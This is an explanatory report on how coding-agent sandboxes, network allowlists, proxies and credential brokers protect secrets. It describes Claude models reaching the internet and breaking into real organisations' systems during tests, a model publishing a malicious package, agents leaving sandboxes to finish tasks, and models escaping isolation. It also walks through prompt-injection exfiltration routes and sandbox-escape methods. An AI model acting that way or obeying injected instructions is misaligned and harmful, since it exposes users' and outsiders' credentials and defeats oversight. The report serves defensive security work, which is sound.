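If a developer using Claude Code adds the shop's `.env` file to the paths that sandboxed commands may not read, a shell command that prints the file will fail. Claude's own Read tool can still open the file, because that tool doesn't run in the sandbox. The developer has to add a separate permission rule for the tool, which is why Apache Magpie's setup includes both kinds of rule. In Codex, the same boundary applies to commands and built-in file operations, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. For unattended runs, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code program inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, which puts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind one boundary.

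Both Claude Code and Codex protect files mainly against changes. By default, their sandboxed commands can write only to the project and temporary folders, but they can read credential files elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, states that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. With the default settings, this protection depends on the network limits, because a command can read the keys but can't freely send them anywhere. The keys still enter the model's context if the command prints them. Users of either product can choose to block such reads.

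A sandbox can also be absent without the user noticing. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, though users can set it to stop instead. On a Mac, Codex won't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen limits.

Even when the sandbox works, users may have to make exceptions, and the shop's test is a likely one. Claude Code sends the sandbox's network traffic through a proxy, which checks the destination, and most database drivers can't use a proxy. The test would fail to connect even if the developer had approved the database's address. Anthropic suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, so the test, the only command that handles the shop's password, may end up running with the user's full access. Anthropic also warns that if the command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script first.

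Docker Sandboxes avoids many of these gaps by putting the entire agent in the virtual machine, where the rest of the home folder doesn't exist. The remaining exposure depends on what the user shares. By default, the agent can write to the real project folder. If a file there is a hard link (a second name for a file stored elsewhere), the agent can read and change that file too. Users can also start a sandbox without a project folder.

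Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. In the first version, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them needed programs on the host. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the code the agent runs is still confined. That doesn't apply to the MCP servers, which Anthropic now treats like any other software the user installs.

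### Approval prompts and what their figures show

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code could read files freely but asked its users for approval before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of agent misuse, which found that developers often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and answering constant requests for approval.

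Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of permission prompts. The company concluded that users pay less attention as prompts accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue. The figure fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless and an attentive user would also approve most of them. To measure attention, Anthropic would need to know how often users approved requests they should have refused. Still, the prompts seldom stopped anything, and an attacker's request would have arrived among many routine ones.

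Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. This can work if they understand the commands and notice problems in time, which is harder when the commands are complex or several agents run at once.

With the sandbox, Claude Code can run commands inside the boundary without asking the user for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many credentials it protected. A sandbox misconfigured to permit everything could reduce prompts even further. Fewer prompts might improve security by leading people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic has not published evidence of this.

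Sandboxing still relies on approvals. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can retry it outside if the user approves. If the user already has a rule allowing the command, the retry runs without a new prompt. An administrator can disable retries outside the sandbox. Anthropic also offers an automatic reviewer, a separate model that reviews actions in place of the user. It catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task, so a sandbox is still useful as a backup.

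### How boundaries fail

Well-known products have had flaws in their boundaries. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Rashidi reports that the rules excluded entries that only persuaded the model to produce bad text and entries that needed the user to switch off the protections.

Some failures happen before the sandbox has any role. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious repository could run commands with the user's full access. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the settings. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Rashidi confirmed two flaws of this kind in the US National Vulnerability Database, one of which could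 have sent a user's Anthropic API key to an attacker. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

A second kind of flaw involves trusted programs on the host. An agent may have permission to write files in the project folder, and a code editor, Git or another program outside the sandbox may later treat one of them as instructions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports such flaws in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* counts seven findings. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes, but Google judged its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them.

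The usual fix is to make the dangerous files read-only inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects its own settings, the shell's start-up files, some editor settings and Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection in Codex for the whole `.git` folder and Codex's own settings. Any list of protected files may be incomplete, which is one of the four general faults that Cohen and colleagues identified. On Linux, Anthropic's separate runtime draws up its list when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later.

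Docker gives the agent a writable project folder by default and tells users to review the agent's changes as they would code from someone they don't trust. Changes to Git hooks are easy to miss because they don't appear in Git's normal list of changes. Clone mode is safer because the agent's changes stay in the virtual machine until the user fetches them.

The third kind is a flaw in the kernel. In 2026, attackers used an error in how Linux handles fragmented network traffic to escape from containers, according to Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*. They first had to be able to run code inside a container, which an agent's sandbox allows by design. Installing a corrected kernel fixes the flaw. US federal agencies had until 30 August to follow the suppliers' guidance and check whether attackers had already broken in.

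A separate kernel for each sandbox limits the damage from such flaws. E2B, which sells microVM sandboxes, says attackers could not have used Copy Fail, another recent Linux flaw, to reach its host machines without a second flaw in Firecracker. E2B has an interest in making this point, but the reasoning is sound for attacks that depend on a shared kernel. Agents can still escape virtual machines. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026), a report on the website of the security company Secure.com, describes how an agent in a Linux virtual machine reached the host Mac's files through a chain of one kernel bug and four design weaknesses. The user had shared only one folder, but the agent could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials without any permission prompt.

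An agent may also escape its sandbox without an attacker's help. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models could find and exploit known kinds of weakness that researchers had built into containers, such as wrong settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. This result and the cases in which Claude left a sandbox to finish a task are reasons to keep even a sandbox for trusted work up to date.

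### Isolation and security monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers. It monitors which processes start and what they open, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. It registered everything the agent did as one process, the virtual machine itself, so it wouldn't raise an alarm if a program inside searched the shared folder for passwords.

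Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A security team can use the logs to work out which credentials to rotate, but a stolen credential may already have been used by then.

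## How is a sandbox's network access limited, and what can leave by permitted routes?

A sandbox can prevent credential theft even after a process has read a file it shouldn't have, as long as the process can't send the contents anywhere. Sandboxes usually limit egress, the network traffic that leaves them, with an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

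Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for Claude Code's sandbox, warns that limits on network access and file access are not effective without each other. If the network is open, a compromised agent can send out any SSH key it can read. If the agent can write anywhere on the disk, it can change something that runs outside the sandbox and reach the network that way.

In the shop, a command could add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the developer's shell runs when it starts. The next time the developer opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access. Some files also connect to other programs. Docker, for example, receives commands through a special file called a socket, and a process that can use this socket can start a container with access to the whole computer. A user who permits access to files like these can therefore undo the network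 limit without changing any network setting.

The two limits also protect different credentials. The test has to read the shop's database password, so hiding files can't protect it and only the network limit can help.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent runs `npm install` to fetch a missing package from `registry.npmjs.org`, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two setups for Linux, a light sandbox and a container, that handle such a request in roughly the same way:

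1. The command starts in its own network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. A direct connection to any other machine fails. So does a DNS look-up, the query that turns a name such as `registry.npmjs.org` into a numeric address.
2. The sandbox has one exit, a socket that leads to a proxy. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on behalf of the programs inside.
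3. Environment variables tell programs to send their web requests to a local port, and a small relay passes those requests to the socket.
4. The `npm` program asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
5. The proxy compares that hostname with the allowlist. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. If not, it refuses.

In the last step, Claude Code prompts the user about a new hostname, which the user can allow once or permanently. Administrators can replace this prompt with an automatic refusal.

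Some programs ignore the environment variables in step 3, as the built-in `fetch` function of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, does by default. Such a program could get past OpenAI's first Windows prototype, but here it gets no connection because the namespace has no other exit.

DNS look-ups need their own limit because they can carry data out of the sandbox. A process can put text in the name it looks up, and that name can reach a server run by the domain's owner. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the company, a cloud provider that rents out sandboxes based on microVMs, applies the same list of domains to look-ups as to connections.

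A sandbox may have none of these limits. By default, Vercel's gives programs unrestricted access to the public internet. Users have to choose a stricter mode, and they can change modes while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests opening the network to install packages and closing it before untrusted code runs. This would suit the shop as long as the `.env` file stayed out of the sandbox while the network was open, because many package managers let a package run its own scripts during installation.

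### What a proxy can see

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with `https`. The program gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy opens a tunnel to that host. The program encrypts everything it sends through the tunnel, so the proxy can't read the request. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way. It can tell the package registry from an attacker's server by hostname, but it can't detect whether the program is downloading or uploading.

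The proxy relies on the hostname that the program gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one, for example through domain fronting. A hostname check is therefore weaker against code written to evade it than against an agent that follows an injected instruction to contact a host that isn't permitted.

Alternatively, a proxy can decrypt the traffic. It accepts the program's encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. Vercel says its firewall can then match a request by its path (the part of the address after the hostname), method (roughly, whether it fetches or sends something), query or headers (lines of information attached to the request). Such a proxy could let the shop's agent download packages but not publish them.

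Decrypting traffic requires much more trust in the proxy. A program accepts an encrypted connection only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed the server's certificate. The proxy has to present its own certificate for every site, so the sandbox must be set up to trust the proxy's certificate authority. Programs in the sandbox then accept the proxy as the real server. Passwords and tokens pass through the proxy in readable form, and if it logs whole requests, the log will contain them too. Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could impersonate any website to those programs. It is safer to keep that key outside the sandbox and to trust the authority only inside it, not on the developer's whole computer.

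Decrypting traffic at the proxy also takes more setup, because some programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities and refuse the connection until someone adds the proxy's. Anthropic acknowledges the extra work of managing certificates, and its sandbox does not decrypt by default. A short list of allowed hostnames may be a reasonable compromise for a developer working alone on a project with no untrusted input, but it is a poor one for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers.

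### The February exercise

A plain allowlist could have stopped the attack in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which an employee pasted in a researcher's prompt and Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate may not hold for similar attacks. On a public benchmark for prompt injection, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The exercise may have used a different model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's explanation of the exercise accounts for much of the gap. Its defences in the model rely on detecting actions that depart from what the user wants. If the user asks only for a summary and a web page tells the agent to send a file somewhere, the mismatch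 is a warning sign. In the exercise, the instruction came from the user, so there was no mismatch to detect.

Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script. That is debatable, since a careful contractor might ask why a setup procedure needs to send cloud keys to an unknown address. A model could also learn to refuse to send keys to such an address, whoever asks and whatever the user intends, but this defence would sometimes fail and would block some legitimate work.

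Regardless of intent, an allowlist without the attacker's address would have blocked the request, and a file rule that hid `~/.aws` would have kept Claude from reading the credentials there. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read that folder. They need approval to contact a new address, but the person approving would have been the same employee who had just agreed to run the prompt, so refusing new addresses automatically would be safer here. To hide the credentials as well, Anthropic gives a setting that blocks reads from the whole home folder (`denyRead: ["~/"]`) but allows them from the project (`allowRead: ["."]`).

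### How files left Claude Cowork

In another case, the allowlist worked as configured and the files still left. The allowlist for Claude Cowork's virtual machine included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without calling the model. An outside researcher or group reported the following attack, which Anthropic describes:

1. A malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and an API key that belonged to the attacker.
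2. Claude read the file, followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It sent those files to Anthropic's Files API, a service for uploading documents, and used the attacker's key to do so.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found `api.anthropic.com` on the list and let the request through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The proxy had checked only where the request was going, not the key in it, which determined whose account would receive the files. If the folder had been the shop's project, the `.env` file could have left by the same route.

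Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. Each virtual machine gets its own session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key even though the key is valid and the destination is permitted. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

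The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests, whereas a proxy in the virtual machine can identify the token that machine received. However, code that took control of the virtual machine's kernel could presumably bypass the proxy, and would then face only the outer hostname check. Anthropic doesn't discuss this disadvantage. The repair does stop the reported attack, in which Claude followed instructions without breaking any security control.

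Anthropic's own allowlist proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. A mature proxy with the same rule would have allowed the same upload. This doesn't quite fit one of the two lessons Anthropic draws from the case, which is to be wary of custom components because its proxy failed while standard tools such as gVisor held.

### Is an allowlist a list of capabilities?

Anthropic now considers it better to think of each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities than to think of the list as a filter on destinations, as it once did. A permitted domain gives the agent every function anyone can reach through that domain. For example, allowing `api.anthropic.com` for model calls had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

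The February exercise shows that the older view still has some use. The attacker wanted the credentials sent to their own address, which a destination filter would have prevented. Blocking every address that isn't on the shop's list removes the simplest way to send data out.

The risk of allowing an address depends on what its host does. A site that only serves documentation is of little use to an attacker, who can't collect what the agent sends there. A host that accepts uploads from anyone is nearly as useful to an attacker as their own server. Hosts that can be made to contact other addresses fall between these two. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox in October 2026 that let data leave through an approved server. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to find a fix.

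The shop's agent needs several hosts, and for each of them the hostname permits more than the task requires:

| Permitted host | What the task needs | What the hostname also permits | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Downloading packages | Publishing a package | Downloads only |
| `github.com` | Fetching code and pushing one branch | Pushing to any repository that accepts the token in the request | One repository and one branch |
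| `api.github.com` | Opening a pull request | Posting comments or creating repositories elsewhere | Pull requests in the shop's repository, with the shop's own token |
| The model's host | Sending the context and receiving replies | Uploading files to another customer's account | The session's own token only |

An agent that can publish to a package registry can use it to leak a password. A developer might overlook this when adding the registry to the list of permitted destinations, because people mostly download from registries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

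A rule that permits only downloads closes this route if the proxy decrypts the traffic. Data could still leave in the text of a download request, but it would reach the registry's operator, not an attacker without access to the registry's records. A private copy of the registry would be stricter, because the agent would not contact the public one.

GitHub is harder to restrict because the agent has to send things there. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let data leave. Almost the same attack used against Cowork would work here. A bug report could contain a token for the attacker's repository and an instruction to push the project there, and a proxy that checks only hostnames would allow the push as an ordinary connection to GitHub. Filtering by HTTP method would not help, because Git uses the same method to fetch code and to push it. The proxy would have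 to check the URL path, which shows the operation and the repository.

Anthropic built a proxy of this kind for Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers. According to the company, all Git traffic goes through a service that checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the session. The real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. In the shop's case, such a proxy would block a push to the attacker's repository.

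None of the rules in the table would block the leak that started the example. The agent is supposed to open a pull request in the shop's repository, and the request that carries `heron-42-quarry` goes to the right host and repository, uses the right token, and performs a permitted operation. The only thing wrong with it is a line in the description. A proxy that decrypts traffic could search the description for credentials, but it would then be acting as an output scanner.

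Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds for the hosts an agent most needs, so before adding a host, the developer should find out who can read what the agent sends there, and with which accounts. A list of two hosts can be less safe than a list of twenty if one of the two accepts uploads from anybody.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

An allowlist also has to be in force, and in 2026 AI laboratories found that some of their own network limits were not. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet in three incidents and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompts to break into fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran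 the tests. In all three incidents, the models obtained outsiders' credentials. A network limit therefore protects other people's credentials as well as the user's.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. It later added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation to say that the models had tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This counterfactual is plausible, because the models had found an open connection and had not broken through a barrier.

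Stating in the prompt that there was no internet access did not limit what the machines could reach, and neither company noticed the error during the tests. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Developers can do a small version of this check by trying to reach an unlisted address from inside the sandbox and confirming that the attempt fails.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks.

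OpenAI then removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, which now use a stored copy of the web. It announced the change in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and included the rule in the wider safety policy it published on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Kitson reports that OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it has stronger security, but considers complete isolation impractical for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

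To test the new limits, OpenAI told its strongest models to try to escape their sandboxes. Some succeeded, and OpenAI contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass the limits, but this claim can only cover attempts it knows about. It also expects that stronger models may find weaknesses it has missed.

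A stored copy of the web suits training because the model mostly needs material to read. A coding agent could also work from stored copies of packages and documentation, but it would still need a live connection to GitHub to deliver its work.

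## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

The shop's agent normally uses a token to show GitHub that it is allowed to open a pull request, but it doesn't need to read the token itself. A credential broker is a trusted component outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests. The processes inside the sandbox then have no copy to print, save or send to an attacker. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for agents that need to log in to other services.

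By keeping a credential out of the sandbox and the context, a broker can eliminate the first two of the five stages in Kenney and colleagues' chain of exposure, the secret's arrival and its copying. It helps much less with the later stages, because an agent without any secrets can still ask the broker to do something destructive.

### One pull request through a broker

Suppose the developer moves `GITHUB_TOKEN` from the `.env` file to a broker on the same computer. The variable still exists inside the sandbox because some programs won't start without it, but its value is now the placeholder `proxy-managed`.

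1. The agent program writes the request to open a pull request and puts the placeholder where the token would go.
2. The sandbox's only exit leads to the broker, which decrypts the request as described in the previous section.
3. The broker checks the request against its policy. The destination is `api.github.com`, and the developer has allowed pull requests in the shop's repository.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
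5. GitHub accepts the token, opens the pull request and replies with its address.
6. The broker logs the request and passes the reply into the sandbox.

Only one line of the request changes on the way:

```
Sandbox to broker:   Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
Broker to GitHub:    Authorization: Bearer ghp_…
```

If an attacker now used a bug report to trick the agent into listing its environment variables in the pull request, the attacker would learn only the word `proxy-managed`.

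In step 3, some products check only the host. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a stricter proxy policy that lets an agent read from GitHub's API but blocks writes. The tutorial's log shows a blocked attempt to add a file to a repository, including the method and path that broke the rule.

A broker can also work without decrypting anything. The agent calls a tool, such as one that opens pull requests, and a program outside the sandbox makes the request with the token. This requires writing a tool for each kind of operation, whereas a decrypting proxy works with ordinary programs such as Git.

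Neither kind of broker would have prevented the shop's original leak. The password came from the other line in `.env`, and the broker would have added the GitHub token to the request that published the password.

### How four products do it

"Don't trust agents with secrets" is one of the four principles behind Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents automatically on repositories. The agent runs in a container without tokens. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes three trusted containers around it: a firewall, an API proxy that can hold the key for the model's host, and a gateway to MCP servers. To read a bug report, the agent calls a tool through the gateway, and a GitHub MCP server in a separate container makes the request with the token. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires a separate key to access the gateway and lets the configuration name the permitted tools.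 This route gives the agent read-only access to GitHub, and its pull requests and comments are held outside the container for later checks.

Docker Sandboxes keeps credentials in the operating system's password store, and a proxy on the host adds them to requests for particular domains. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists six domains for the GitHub setting, including `gist.github.com`, where people publish snippets of text. The proxy can fetch the token from a password manager or by running `gh auth token`, which returns the token the developer already uses with GitHub's command-line program. This is convenient, but it lets the agent do anything that token permits.

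In Claude Code on the web, the Git program inside the sandbox has a limited credential, which a proxy verifies and exchanges for the real GitHub token. The proxy serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It also refuses requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface, probably because a GraphQL request doesn't name the repository in its address, which makes it harder to check. This disables `gh pr`, the usual command for opening a pull request, so the agent has to use built-in tools or GitHub's REST interface.

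Anthropic described the branch check mentioned in the previous section when it announced the proxy in October 2025. According to its current documentation, the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, but it does reject branch deletions and pushes of anything that isn't a branch. To stop an agent from pushing to the main branch, a developer now has to set a protection rule on GitHub.

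Claude Cowork gives the sandbox a weak credential. In the local version that Anthropic described in May 2026, the user's credentials stayed in the computer's password store. The virtual machine received a single-session token with reduced permissions, which could expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own credentials. The proxy that stopped the file-upload attack uses this token to recognise requests. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that the tokens in a cloud sandbox expire within hours and that tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services.

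| Product | Where the real credential stays | What the sandbox holds | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | API proxy and containers behind the tool gateway | A key to the gateway | Permitted tools, with read-only access to GitHub |
| Docker Sandboxes | The host's password store | A placeholder | The domains listed for the service |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's servers | A limited Git credential and a placeholder | The repositories attached to the session |
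| Claude Cowork in the cloud | Anthropic's servers | Session tokens that expire within hours | The tokens' permissions and the network allowlist |

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a fleet of healthcare agents, with a small broker beside each agent. An audit of the fleet had found credentials in shell start-up files, `.env` files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The broker also limits the number and size of requests, which slows bulk misuse of a credential.

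### What a token's scope and lifetime limit

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service that receives a fixed API key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. Moving the key to a broker doesn't change this. Ganesan notes that secrets in vaults and proxies are still bearer tokens, so a thief who got one out of the broker could use it from anywhere. The harm would depend on the token.

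A token's scope is the set of things it permits. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can be limited to particular repositories and permissions. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, a tutorial for agents on Google's platform, recommends one with write access to code, pull requests and issues in chosen repositories. The shop's agent needs only one repository and has no reason to write issues. A narrow scope limits what a thief or a misled agent can do, but it can't restrict the agent to its task, because no GitHub permission covers only pull requests that fix the failing test.

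Some systems base an agent's access on two sets of permissions. When Mistral's GitHub app works on a user's behalf, it gets the narrower of the user's permissions and its own, according to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, checks the delegating user's permissions on every request, so the sandbox loses any permission that the user loses.

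A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works. Most of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian retested still worked years later, and expiry after even a month would have made them useless. Short lifetimes help less when a thief uses the token at once or an injected instruction misleads the agent during the session, because an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. Obtaining each new token may also require a long-lived credential. For agents that use Claude, GitHub offers workload identity federation to avoid this. The automated job presents signed proof of its identity and receives a temporary credential, so the owner has no permanent API key to store.

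A third property ties the token to a private key. *AI Identity* (2026) describes proof-of-possession tokens, which require a fresh signature over each request's method, address and time. A copied token is useless without the key. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines all three properties. Whenever one agent hands part of a task to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and usable only by the receiving agent. The signature identifies the requesting agent but doesn't show that the request serves the user's task.

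Ganesan proposes going further by keeping keys in secure hardware and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do. A trusted program, not the model, would determine which site each signature is for. This is still only a design, and current practice is far behind it. In the analysis of MCP servers that Ganesan cites, only 8.5% used OAuth. Rashidi's July 2026 review lists only two papers on how agents should receive credentials.

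A narrow token also helps only if the agent can't reach a broader one. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) warns that code editors and other developer tools forward the developer's credentials for convenience, and that these can override a scoped token. The agent's access then depends on which programs the developer has open, so a check at the start of a long session may miss credentials forwarded later.

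### The Corvic evaluation

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer. Code in the product's sandbox names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's site. The researchers ran 16 probes in seven groups across two experiments, one with a connector to FRED, an economic data service, and one with a connector to GitHub. They set the expected result of each probe before running it.

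A test that looks only for leaks would also pass a sandbox with no network connection. The researchers therefore included an authenticated call that had to succeed and calls to unrelated sites that had to receive no credential. The authenticated call, to GitHub, succeeded and returned the account's identity, although the code had supplied no token. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered, rejected a request because it carried no authentication.

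The code also searched for credentials inside the sandbox. It found none in the 20 environment variables, in `/proc/self/environ` or at 12 common file locations. It also got no response from two addresses where programs on cloud machines can often get credentials.

All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. The vault was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED takes it in the web address, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Nothing leaked, though a user in a hurry might paste the key into the code to get around the error. The fault also makes the first experiment less informative, because a broker that never attached a credential would pass the echo test. The GitHub experiment repeated that test with two echo services and a working connector.

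The researchers were testing their own employer's product. They picked the 16 probes by hand, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Even if the probes had been a random sample of attacks, a broker that failed 17% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 16. The probes did not include redirects, a hostile destination or an agent under prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues consider a test with an established prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next step.

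The researchers also scored the risk from eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the researchers had little commercial reason to exaggerate the risks that remain with their product.

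### Misusing a token without seeing it

Ganesan describes a case from 2025 in which an attacker posted a malicious issue in a public repository. An agent connected to GitHub through an MCP server read the issue, followed its instructions, read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker never needed to see the token, which covered every repository the user could reach. A broker that checked only the destination would have approved every request. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent out of the private ones.

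Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. Docker Sandboxes, for example, forwards requests from the sandbox to an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), a program on the host that holds the developer's private SSH keys and signs with them. Forwarding is on by default, and according to Docker, any process in the sandbox can request a login or a signature. A malicious package could therefore push code in the developer's name without copying a key, if the network rules allowed the connection.

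GitHub similarly warns that the API proxy in Agentic Workflows isn't meant to control which code inside the agent's container may use it. A script the agent downloads may be able to call the model at the owner's expense.

Adding a credential to a broker can also let sessions reach more hosts. In Anthropic's cloud environments, users can store a key as a network secret, and a proxy adds it to requests for the hosts they list. With some exceptions, every session in that environment can then reach those hosts, even if its allowlist doesn't include them. Anthropic never attaches these secrets to requests to the main public package registries, so an agent can't use a stored key to publish a package there.

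The broker can prevent some misuse if its policy covers operations as well as hosts. For the shop, it could allow new pull requests and refuse all other write operations. Kenney and colleagues also recommend human approval for deletions, publication and changes to permissions. Approval requests should be rare enough for people to read them properly.

### Credentials in the reply

The reply to a brokered request can contain a credential. Docker gives the example of an error message that repeats the request's headers, including the token the proxy added. For user-defined secrets, Docker's proxy searches the reply and masks the value before passing it on. It recognises the original string and three encoded forms, including base64. It misses a secret that the service has split across several fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions.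 Masking can also make the reply unreadable to the program that receives it.

This search is relatively easy because the proxy has the exact string to look for, which it doesn't have for other people's credentials. If the agent used the broker to read an old bug report containing the password `heron-42-quarry`, the password would enter the context like any other text.

Sometimes the purpose of a request is to obtain a credential, as when a program signs in and receives a token. Docker normally replaces these tokens with placeholders as well, but an add-on can turn this off and receive the real ones.

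### The broker as a target

A broker stores in one place credentials that would otherwise be scattered across many files and machines. This makes them easier to rotate, but a single break-in can expose them all. Kenney and colleagues cite a breach at Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for applications on its platform. The disclosure does not establish that the intruder took every secret. Hugging Face advised the affected customers to replace their secrets.

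The same reasoning applies to a broker on the developer's own computer, though it protects fewer credentials. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy that gives the sandbox substitute tokens, which work only behind that proxy. An attacker who wants the real keys therefore has to attack the proxy. An attacker would gain even more from GitHub's gateway, since it can use the host's Docker socket and so probably offers control of the whole machine as well as the tokens.

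The way a broker obtains or stores its credentials can create another vulnerability. Docker's proxy can run a command on the host to fetch a secret. If that command used a script in the shared project folder, the agent could rewrite the script, and the host would run it with the user's full access. Docker tells users to keep such scripts outside any folder the sandbox can write to. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker saves the secrets in a file that any program running as the same user can read. A sandboxed process can't reach that file unless the user shares the folder containing it, but an agent running without a sandbox can.

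### Tools that need the credential locally

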